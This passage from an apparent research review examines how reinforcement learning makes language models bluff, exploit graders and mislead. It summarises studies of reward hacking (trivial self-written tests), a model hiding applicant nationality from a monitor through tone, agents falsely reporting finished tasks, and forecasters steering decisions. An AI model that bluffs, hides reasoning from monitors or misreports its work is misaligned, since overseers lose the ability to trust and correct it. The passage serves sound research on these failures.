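So κ is the extra margin that honesty needs while the model is still learning what to say about correct programs. On Datalog, κ is larger by a factor of about 1/b, because a correct DERIVABLE usually comes with a proof and earns about 1. The derivation covers one small update and replaces the coupling between each pair of programs with an average.

In all four models where they measured it, s was between 0.89 and 1.03, so before reinforcement learning an update on any one program moved the verdict on every program by nearly the same amount. For both code models, this puts the threshold for an immediate rise in honesty at a pr/b of about 2.1 instead of 1.

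The margin shrinks as the model settles on CORRECT for correct programs, because their groups become unanimous and W_c falls. A run that starts between the two thresholds should therefore become less honest at first and recover later. On easier Datalog the dip was mild, from 99% to 84–94% and back to 94–98%. On code, at a ratio of 1.25, the 3B coder's honesty fell from 66% before training to 0% at step 30, stayed there until about step 60 and had climbed to 39% by step 100. At step 40 this run was indistinguishable from the one at 0.95, which was also at 0% and never recovered.

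If correct programs cause the dip, training without them should remove it, and in one run it did. Trained at 1.25 on faulty programs alone, the coder answered BUGGY on 92% of held-out faulty programs at step 10 and on all of them at step 20. But by step 30 it also answered BUGGY on every correct program. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports a weaker version of this effect in larger models. Reinforcement learning on debugging tasks, with unit tests as the only reward, reduced the rate at which models left correct code unchanged from 30.6% to 19.3% for a 4B model and from 31.1% to 26.9% for a 27B model.

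The coupling also helps explain why bluffing spread so quickly. When Bottman and Oblomkov sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 underivable puzzles from the easier Datalog model, it bluffed at least once on only 61 of them. By the waiting-time argument, such a rare answer should take a long time to spread, yet at a ratio of 0.80 honesty was down to 1–2% by step 40. The early updates on derivable puzzles pushed the model toward answering DERIVABLE on underivable ones too, even if it had not yet sampled any bluffs.

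A model that had already settled on its answers to derivable puzzles stayed honest longer. At a ratio of 0.60, it was still 97% honest at step 20, compared with 59% for the model without that prior practice. By step 60 both were at 0%. Prior practice seems to have delayed the loss of honesty rather than prevented it, though this compares only one run of each.

The KL penalty offered no real protection either. Its strength was 0.001, and at a ratio of 0.95 bluffing led by only 0.03 points. In the two-answer model from the previous section, even that lead would let the odds of bluffing grow by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion, before the penalty stopped the growth.

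Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, found a similar coupling in a different kind of training, where a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote. Weights that affect a single problem receive training signal only from that problem, while weights that shift all answers together receive it from every problem. With enough problems, the shared shift can outweigh the problem-specific updates, and the model collapses to giving the same answer to everything. A small network built so that no update could shift all its answers together never collapsed, but adding a shared bias made it collapse.

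Ding also tried to predict collapse from couplings measured before training. The best predictor was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and most of its errors were missed collapses. One version of the network that looked entirely safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions fail partly because training changes the couplings, so values of s or κ measured at the start of a long run may not hold for the rest of it.

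### Paying too much for honesty

Since updates on correct programs affect the model's verdicts on faulty ones, updates on faulty programs must also affect its verdicts on correct ones. If r is high enough, the push toward BUGGY from faulty programs outweighs the push toward CORRECT from correct ones, and the model starts to report bugs in correct programs.

Bottman and Oblomkov used the couplings measured before training to estimate this ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.15–2.2 for both code models. After training at a ratio of 2, the coder called 79% of correct programs correct and Phi called 78%, about the same as before training (80% and 74%). At a ratio of 3, these rates fell to 45% and 52%, while both models' scores on faulty programs rose to around 90%. Testing only faulty programs would therefore make the models look very honest.

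A developer therefore cannot secure honesty just by raising the reward for it. In the code task, the ceiling is barely above the ratio at which honesty rises from the start, so nearly every reward setting causes either an early dip in honesty or false reports of bugs. Easier Datalog has a wider range of workable ratios. Its estimated ceiling is about 4, and the highest ratio tested, 3, did little harm.

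### Generous rewards, then a cut

If practice can make honesty the better-rewarded choice, a developer might reward honest verdicts generously until the model is good at them, then lower the reward. The cut is safe as long as p_t r/b stays above 1 at the new reward, with p_t measured on the trained model.

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on easier Datalog. They trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95 and trained for another 100 steps. By the time of the cut, the success rate had risen to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. Bluffs rose to about 8% of sampled answers between steps 21 and 60 after the cut, but they received less reward than the attempts and fell back to under 2%.

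They also ran the generous phase with the lottery. The model was 98–100% honest throughout those 100 steps, but its success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, now with the checker, bluffs grew to 57% of answers within 80 steps. Honesty fell to 29% before the model's skill caught up and brought it back to 83%. A long record of honest answers was not enough to keep bluffing away once the reward favored it. (The comparison isn't perfect, because it involves only one run of each kind.)

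On harder Datalog, the generous phase was 200 steps of practice under a reward that gave nothing for unproved claims. All three runs that followed stayed at least 67% honest for 160 steps, whereas untrained models had fallen to 4–15% under the same reward. Practice had raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77 and the ratio from 0.92 to 1.07.

### What collapsed models still represent

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, provides the evidence that collapsed models can still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe to the easier Datalog model before reinforcement learning, when it classified 99% of held-out puzzles correctly. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

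The probe still scored a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one 92–99% of the time. But the scores of underivable puzzles had risen, so at its original cutoff the probe now labeled 55–98% of them derivable. The models still represented the difference but had stopped reporting it, so "bluffing" is a fair word for what they did.

It is less clear what the probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a probe is fitted only on cases where the true answer and the expected answer coincide, those cases cannot show which of the two it has learned to detect. The original Datalog model was almost always honest, so the same doubt applies here. The probe might measure how strongly the model leans toward saying DERIVABLE, and training might have increased that leaning on all puzzles. Even then, the leaning would differ between true and false claims, so information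 about the truth remains in the network. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

### When more steps help

How honest a run looks depends heavily on when someone measures it. The table gives the percentage of honest verdicts in four of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs.

| Run | Step 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier Datalog at 0.95, checker | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
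| Easier Datalog at 0.95, lottery | 86 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier Datalog after practice, at 0.90, checker | 98 | 95 | 84 | 62 | 49 | not run |
| 3B coder at 1.25, checker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 39 | not run |

At step 80, the practiced model at 0.90 was the most honest of the four, but its honesty was falling fast. The first two runs were close to zero, and only one of them recovered. The trend over the last few evaluations would not have distinguished those two either. Knowing the model's current success rate and whether it was still making attempts would have helped more.

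In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) saw the same kind of reversal in a longer run. They trained a 1.7B model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers. Around step 80, the model said "I don't know" on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it did so on only 10%. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the same race explains both outcomes, though nobody has run the lottery control on these puzzles.

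A collapse can last even after honesty starts to earn a higher reward than lying, because a rare honest answer becomes common as slowly as a rare lie does. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace a similar collapse to this effect in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. In their maze task, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and retreating to a safe square earned a smaller fixed reward. The model soon stopped looking for the goal at every fixed reward they tried from 0.3 upwards.

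Phi may have been stuck in this way at a ratio of 0.95. By step 100 it answered BUGGY on only 3% of faulty programs, but 85% of the counterexamples it still offered worked, so p_t r/b for those attempts was about 1.14. Those attempts may have been on unusually easy programs. If they were not, Phi's dishonesty also rested on training dynamics, because honest answers would have earned more reward but Phi gave so few of them that it would have been slow to learn this.

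Any forecast that extends a rule for single updates over a long run is also open to doubt. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) used a similar first-order method to predict which changes to a learned grader would affect a model most. For a set of controlled changes, the predicted ranking was right early in training, but by steps 160–200 the actual ranking had largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.77). For three real upgrades of the grader, the predicted order held to the end. Bottman and Oblomkov's rule gives only the direction of the next update, and they needed a separate simulation to predict where a run would finish.

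Greater skill helped honesty in all of these experiments because the checker rewarded exactly the skill that honest answers required. Bottman and Oblomkov note that in earlier work on flawed rewards, by contrast, more capable systems exploited the flaw more. Their own models had little chance to do so because every bluff earned the same reward, b, however clever it was.

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted 30 to 200 steps. The starting models already succeeded at the honest task 66–77% of the time, so they had plenty of valid attempts to learn from. Every code result comes from a single run per setting. Bottman and Oblomkov say they have not tested whether the threshold holds for larger models or for open-ended tasks, where there may be no checker that can confirm an honest answer.

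## Honesty that depends on feedback from listeners, graders and training labels

In Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a bluff earned the same reward at the last step as at the first. In many other settings, the reward for a misleading statement depends on how a listener or grader reacts to it, and that reaction changes over time. People learn to discount a biased adviser, and developers retrain a grader on a model's latest answers. Labels that describe a model's behaviour at the start of training also go out of date. Whether a model stays honest may then depend on how fast it changes and how fast its listeners, grader or labels change.

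### A biased adviser

Suppose an adviser knows a number x between 0 and 1, and a listener who doesn't know it has to choose an action y. The listener's ideal action is x, and the adviser's is x + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between y and their ideal. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the listener can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 what rational players would do.

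The adviser would not report x exactly, because if the listener believed every number, the adviser would do better by adding b. A listener who expected this would subtract b, and the adviser would then gain by adding more. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the adviser reveals only which of a few intervals contains x, and the listener chooses the middle of that interval.

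Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. At a boundary t between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the listener's two actions, so the adviser's ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between them. With b = 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The listener chooses 0.15 or 0.65, and the adviser's ideal action at the boundary is 0.4, halfway between them. A smaller bias allows more detail, with up to seven intervals at b = 0.01. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

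A result about how much information an adviser conveys doesn't by itself show whether the adviser is honest. If the true value is x, an adviser who names the interval containing x is honest but vague. One who always reports x + 0.1 is dishonest, even though a listener who knows the bias can recover x almost exactly.

### Advice that never settles

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the rational adviser with Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. It keeps a table of estimated payoffs, with one entry for each combination of a value of x and a message. After sending a message and receiving a payoff u, it updates the matching entry:

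new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × u,

where α is the learning rate. A softmax over the estimates makes messages with higher estimates more likely, and with a small probability the algorithm sends a random message instead.

The listener has a large advantage in this set-up because it always knows the adviser's current policy. It responds to each message by choosing the average x among the cases where the adviser would send that message. It never tries to influence what the adviser learns, which is a reasonable assumption if each listener is one of many. The proofs also assume noisy payoffs, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, very little remaining randomness in the choice of messages, and a bias greater than half the gap between neighbouring values of x.

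Under these assumptions, Calvano and colleagues prove that if the adviser's policy converges, it must end up close to an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game. They also prove that the policy has zero probability of settling near any of those equilibria, so it keeps changing indefinitely.

The equilibrium with two intervals at b = 0.1 shows why. It needs only two messages, but the adviser has as many messages as there are values of x. If the rest go unused, the listener receives them only when the adviser sends something at random. They then carry no information about x, so the listener responds with 0.5. When x is 0.4, the adviser's ideal action is 0.5, but the listener would respond to the equilibrium message with 0.65. The adviser therefore learns to send a spare message, and the equilibrium breaks down.

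The adviser could also use several of the spare messages as synonyms for the same interval, but this is unstable too. If one synonym happens to be sent at slightly higher values of x, the listener responds to it with a slightly higher action. The adviser then has more reason to send it when x is high and less when x is low, so the difference grows.

Calvano and colleagues simulated the game 1,000 times with 21 possible values of x, at biases of 0.1 and 0.2. Every run ended in a cycle. The adviser used the same message for all the highest values. For each lower value, it kept learning to send a message it had been using for a higher one. Eventually it hardly used the lowest message at all, so the listener treated that message as uninformative. The adviser then began using it for values near the middle, and this shift continued. Still, at any moment most of the lower values had distinguishable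 messages, so the listener could infer x more precisely than in the best equilibrium, and both sides earned more on average.

More training doesn't use up this protection, as it does when a rare lie is merely slow to be learned. The adviser keeps finding exaggerations that benefit it, but the listener adjusts at once and the benefit disappears. The messages still carry information, but they aren't honest, because they have no fixed meaning and the adviser never stops inflating them.

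Shared interests did not produce perfectly informative advice either. With b = 0, every run settled on a policy that achieved at least 98% of the possible gain over babbling, but none reached 100%, even when the adviser started out revealing everything. Random messages make a listener cautious, so it acts closer to the middle than the message suggests, and the adviser learns to exaggerate to compensate. Reducing the softmax randomness very slowly nearly always led to full revelation. But with a biased adviser, slowing the reduction beyond some point made the final cycles worse for the adviser, so a developer who doesn't know whether interests conflict can't simply choose the slowest schedule.

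### If the listener is slow

A listener who adapts more slowly than the adviser could break this arrangement. Calvano and colleagues extended their proofs only to listeners who learn faster than the adviser. They conjecture, but did not test, that an adviser facing a slow listener would respond to outdated behaviour and overcorrect, and that the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling. However, they cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both sides learn by reinforcement and still communicate a good deal, so the listener may not need to adapt instantly.

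In the extreme case, the listener takes every number literally and never adapts. With b = 0.1, the adviser learns to report x + 0.1, or 1 when x is above 0.9. The listener's average squared error is then about 0.009, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium and 0.083 under babbling. So the listener is misled nearly every time but is still closer to the truth on average than a rational listener in equilibrium. If the conjecture is right, the worst outcomes probably lie somewhere in between, where the listener corrects for last month's exaggeration but the adviser has already changed its reports.

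Language models report x + b without any training on the game. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the adviser's role, told them the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the models' numbers were within 0.002 of x + b. At 0.12, excluding one model that often broke the required format, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximize their payoff barely changed how much they revealed.

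The newer reasoning models could also play the equilibrium strategy. When a prompt told them how many intervals to use, they named a correct one in 20–99% of their messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but don't use it unprompted. Using it would not have raised their payoff, though. Once a listener corrects for the bias, the adviser loses b² on average, and vagueness adds to that loss. The adviser does better by exaggerating more than the listener expects. Reinforcement learning on the adviser's payoff would reward that exaggeration, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not train the models.

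### Graders that learn from the model's answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a neural network that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. Many developers therefore retrain the grader periodically on the model's newest answers. This gives the model some influence over its grader, because its answers become the grader's training data.

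Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculated what that influence does to the gradient. Let θ be the model's weights and φ the grader's. Let J(θ, φ) be the model's average score, minus the usual KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the grader's weights after retraining on the model's answers. The full gradient of the score with respect to θ is then

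∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

Standard algorithms treat the grader as fixed, so they compute only ∂J/∂θ. They omit the other part of the gradient, the parameter-steering gradient, which measures how much a change in the model's answers would raise or lower the model's score by altering the retrained grader.

In the setting that Gauthier and colleagues study, the steering term discourages exploitation, so leaving it out removes a deterrent. The omission can look like a safety feature because a model trained with the full gradient might learn to give answers that make its grader more generous, and without the steering term the algorithm doesn't account for that benefit.

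Their simplest version shows why. Suppose that retraining moves the grader's score for each answer toward the answer's true value. The steering term for an answer is then approximately

−(grader's score − true value) × (squared length of the score's gradient),

where the squared length measures how easily retraining changes that score. Say the grader gives 8 points to an answer that is worth 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a squared length of 1, one retraining step on that answer lowers its score by 0.3, to 7.7. The steering term is negative, so it pushes the model away from the answer. For an underrated answer it is positive. A high score that retraining will soon remove is worth less to a model whose training takes the next grader into account.

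Without the term, the model moves toward whatever the grader currently overrates. Retraining the grader may correct that error, but by then the model has begun to exploit another. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

The first demonstration used a toy problem where each answer is a list of ten numbers and its true value peaks at one known point. The grader was a small network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training first moved toward the peak and then drifted away, while training with an approximate steering term converged to the peak.

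The collapse depended heavily on the grader. A grader with 256 units per layer largely eliminated it, even without the steering term. Ordinary training also came close to the peak when the small grader kept training on every answer the model had given, but training it on the latest 500 answers instead of only the latest one did not reliably help. So the missing term does most harm when the grader is too small to represent what people value or loses what it learned from earlier corrections. A developer can change both, though doing so takes more computing power.

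### The test on a language model

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, a grader scored them, and the algorithm trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer. The grader was a small pretrained network, and the researchers retrained only its final layer.

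They compared this standard method with two versions of the correction, which they added to the score when choosing the best answer. One version queries the source of the preference labels about every candidate answer to measure how far the grader overrates it. The other needs no extra labels and estimates the grader's errors from how its predictions changed in its last update, on the assumption that the errors being corrected then are still present. In a later check, this estimate got the direction of the grader's error right for about 93% of candidates.

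They then asked the trained models 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had a larger language model judge the answers in pairs.

| Correction | Wins over standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses extra preference labels | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Uses only the grader's past updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

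The 63% overstates what a developer could expect, because that version used preference information that the model in standard training did not have when it chose an answer. The 55% is a fairer comparison, but the effect is small and comes from one training run. Neither comparison includes the model before training, so neither shows whether standard training made it less truthful.

The preferences came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model rather than from people. It rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. A correction that uses those ratings favors answers the original model would have given, much as a KL penalty does, which may explain part of the gain.

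Some of the wins may also come from caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently alter DNA, the model from standard training correctly answered that none do, while the model with the label-based correction declined to answer. Declining avoids false statements, but it doesn't make a model more honest if the model could have answered correctly.

The correction would probably fail if the labels were systematically wrong. Retraining moves the grader toward whatever the labelers prefer. If they overrate a persuasive falsehood and the grader has not yet learned to, the steering term is positive for that falsehood, which makes a model trained with the full gradient more likely to produce it. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this, since their theory and experiments treat the labels as the true standard. They also say that their language-model experiments are limited in scale, and that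 the theory requires the grader's training problem to have a single best solution, a condition their measurements on the toy grader did not support.

### Explanations trained on out-of-date labels

Developers can also train a model to report on its own behaviour. The labels describe the model as it was when they were collected, but the training changes how the model behaves, so a model that learned the labels perfectly would give a false account of itself.

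Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, experimented with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In their main task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: A", then says whether removing the hint would change its answer, and if so, to what. They ran the original model with and without each hint to obtain the correct explanations, and trained the model on those. Its answers to the questions drifted despite a KL penalty on them.

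For some questions, the old training label and the trained model's current behaviour called for different explanations. When the model's explanation matched one of the two, it was usually the one that fit current behaviour: 79% of the time in the hint task, 82% when the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% when it explained whether a user's stated role affected its refusals. The training labels never included the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

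A fresh copy of the original model, trained on labels that described the drifted model's behaviour, predicted that behaviour less accurately than the drifted model did. The new behaviour was therefore not just easier to explain.

Their explanation is that the model learns to report on its answers using the same computation that produces them. To test this, they copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured how far this shifted the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the KL penalty and 0.20 in the original model. In the terms of Friedl and colleagues' code example, training seems to have favored reporting over predicting the label, at least when the labels remained mostly right.

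Without the KL penalty the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the original behaviour better than the current one. Behaviour had also drifted much further. During training, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original in about 54% of cases, compared with 86% with the penalty. Guo and colleagues tried several other changes:

| Change to the training | Did explanations match current behaviour better than original behaviour? |
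|---|---|
| KL penalty at 0.5% of its usual weight | Yes |
| All explanation labels from a Llama model instead of Qwen | Yes, but accuracy fell from 88% to 69% |
| Extra training on chat logs or on warm, empathetic replies | Yes |
| Learning rate ten times as high | Yes, by a wider margin but with lower accuracy |
| Learning rate half as high | No |
| Training only a small set of added weights | No, unless the set was large enough |

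To test how accurate the labels must be, they generated new labels at every step and made a fixed share of them agree with the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels agreed, and explanations became inaccurate at 60% or less. The model's answers were about equally far from the original model's in all of these runs, so the share of agreeing labels mattered more than how close the model stayed to the original.

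That threshold probably doesn't carry over to other settings. Coupling still appeared even though the Llama labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The threshold experiment also used a learning rate five times the usual one, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage. Guo and colleagues call their account incomplete and cite the learning-rate results as evidence against it, because more drift accompanied stronger coupling in those results.

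The results with added data are the most encouraging for longer training. Adding warm replies and chat logs to the training data changed how the model responded to hints, and its explanations changed to match without any new labels. The model also explained most of its answers to nonsense questions about invented science, though it had received no explanation training on that subject. The basic effect also appeared in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. However, the runs were short, most of them under eight hours.

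More importantly, nothing in this training rewarded a false explanation. If a grader gave higher scores to a model that denied any influence from the hint, the model would earn less reward for an accurate report. The KL penalty would not directly prevent the model from learning to give false explanations, because it applied to the model's answers but not its explanations. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and they write that it remains to be seen whether faithful explanations survive if models learn to deceive.

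## How longer reward horizons create a reason to mislead

Some lies lower a model's reward at first and raise it later. Whether training favors such a lie depends on how far ahead the algorithm counts reward.

Suppose an agent overstates its progress to a supervisor. It loses 0.2 points now by writing the false report, then gains 1 point 20 steps later because the supervisor believed it. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the later point is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the agent loses about 0.08 points overall by lying. At γ = 0.95, the later point is worth about 0.36, so the agent gains about 0.16. It breaks even when γ is about 0.923.

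With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, every extra training step makes the agent more honest, because the algorithm gives little weight to the lie's delayed benefit. At γ = 0.95, the same agent with the same supervisor has a reason to lie. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, which amounts to not discounting rewards within the episode. Lengthening the task under GRPO can therefore have the same effect as raising γ. Lying loses the agent 0.2 in reward if the episode ends before the benefit arrives and gains it 0.8 if the episode ends afterwards.

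A longer horizon also adds noise. Suppose each step adds random variation to the reward with a standard deviation of 1. At γ = 0.95, the discounted total has a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is 20 times the lie's gain. Detecting that gain at two standard errors takes about 3,300 samples each of the lie and the truth. At γ = 0.99, the noise more than doubles, but the gain rises to 0.62, so about 1,050 samples of each are enough. Without a discount, an episode of 1,000 steps requires about 12,500 samples of each. Extending the horizon therefore makes the lie easier to learn while the extra steps capture more of the delayed benefit, but harder once they add only noise.

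It is also hard to tell which action earned the reward. If an agent takes 50 actions, one of which is a lie, and receives a single score at the end, GRPO gives the lie the same credit as the other 49. Only comparisons across many episodes can separate the lie's effect from theirs. But noise and poor credit assignment don't reverse the average update, so they only delay the model learning to lie. Larger batches and better credit assignment, which developers want for long tasks anyway, shorten that delay.

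### Short-sighted learners and an outer loop

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether a short horizon reliably hides a delayed incentive. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent 0.5 points now and earns it 1 point on the next step. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per step, and constant defection averages −0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0, however, the algorithm counts only the current step's reward, and defecting always earns more on that step. The researchers wanted the agent to defect, because that would show the delayed incentive had stayed hidden.

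In another test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Zero is the best prediction for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step.

Ordinary learners almost never pursued the delayed benefit in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side, regularly compares them, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often gave up immediate reward for later reward. They did so more often when the comparisons were more frequent.

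Cooperation appeared even when each comparison covered a single step, so the outer loop's longer horizon can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, and receives the benefit of that earlier choice when the comparison takes place. The same correlation affected Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating most of the time, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

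They also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who got recommendations they disliked came back less often. Recommenders trained with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately, but also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Weaker recommenders apparently could not exploit the incentive even after the outer loop had revealed it, so a test on a weak model may be a poor guide to how a stronger one behaves.

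The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to another. It returned the results of both simple tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison at every step. It did not help in the news simulation, probably because the copies grew different and came to need different recommendations.

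Language-model developers run their own outer loop if they compare finished models on long-run results, such as how many users return, and build the next model from the best one. This loop can still favor models for their long-run results when the training algorithm itself counts only short-term rewards.

### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately used a short horizon as a safety method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

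MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, in which two or more actions together earn a reward that none could earn alone. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem, so it earned a high training reward but scored low on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower training reward but wrote better code.

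The second experiment involved concealment. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference in its decision. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor rarely flagged it. With MONA, the later decision no longer affected the reward for the summary, and changing an applicant's nationality had little effect on the results.

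The penalty did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before reinforcement learning, which made the covert method easier to find. A habit that looks like good behaviour can therefore steer training toward hidden bad behaviour.

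The team later reported that in early versions of the coding task, the starting model tried to hack so rarely that even ordinary reinforcement learning left it well behaved. That good behaviour depended on what the model happened to try, whereas MONA removes the incentive to hack. In a simple grid world, the team started training with a policy that already hacked, and MONA removed the hacking.

In that grid world, the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in and score twice. With a horizon of one step, the agent did the intended task, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were very noisy, though, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Developers who want better performance therefore have a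 reason to choose a horizon closer to those that produce hacking.

Longer training also changed which hack the model learned in the loan task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it first learned one that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, then a better one that relied on the two steps working together.

MONA does not prevent a lie that is rewarded within a single step, such as a flattering answer that a user rates highly. A model can also gain approval by making an action look more promising than it is. The protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on actual outcomes. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The model in training then learned to signal nationality to the frozen one. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider the risks of those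 systems limited, and MONA also keeps models from learning good plans that an overseer would not foresee.

### Misleading reports in long tasks

Some current agents already give false reports in multi-step tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. The runs averaged 16 turns, and each task included a source of pressure, such as a broken tool or a notice that threatened the agent's future use. A language model then judged whether the agent's reports contradicted or hid what the agent had already observed.

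In one task, agents had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher task-completion score, so training on that score would reward the false report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading reports most often. In one run it used up its query quota without deleting any messages, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. The judge found few misleading reports from GPT-6 Astra and none from Claude Opus 5. Long tasks under pressure evidently don't make every model deceptive, but we can't tell from these results whether the honest models stay honest because of incentives or training dynamics.

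*LH-Deception* (2025) describes a test closer to the discount example. A performer agent does a series of tasks in which early results constrain later ones, while a supervisor agent keeps updating its trust in the performer. An early lie could therefore affect many later tasks. But both benchmarks evaluate models that are already trained. To find out whether a longer reward horizon makes a language model less honest, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different horizons and compare their reports.

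### Forecasts that change the outcome

A model that only makes predictions can also gain by misleading people, if they act on what it predicts. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a manager must choose between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. The manager picks the one the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a standard rule that rewards honesty as long as forecasts don't affect events.

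An honest forecast leads the manager to choose A and earns an average score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, so the false forecast about A is never tested. B's result is easier to predict, so the average score rises to −0.56.

Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. The manager relies on the more favorable forecast for each project. If a dishonest forecaster says 20% for A and an honest one says 50%, the manager still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster averages −0.92 − (−0.69), or about −0.22. Steering the manager toward a more predictable project no longer helps, because it would raise both scores equally.

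Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the manager makes the best choice and both forecasters are honest about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this, so such an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information.

In a simulation with eight possible actions, ordinary training taught a forecaster to steer the decision. It became more accurate about the actions that were easy to predict and less accurate overall. Zero-sum training avoided this and also corrected forecasters that had already learned to steer. The ordinary training in this simulation deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision in the gradient. Training on past data would leave this effect out, because a forecast can't change what has already happened.

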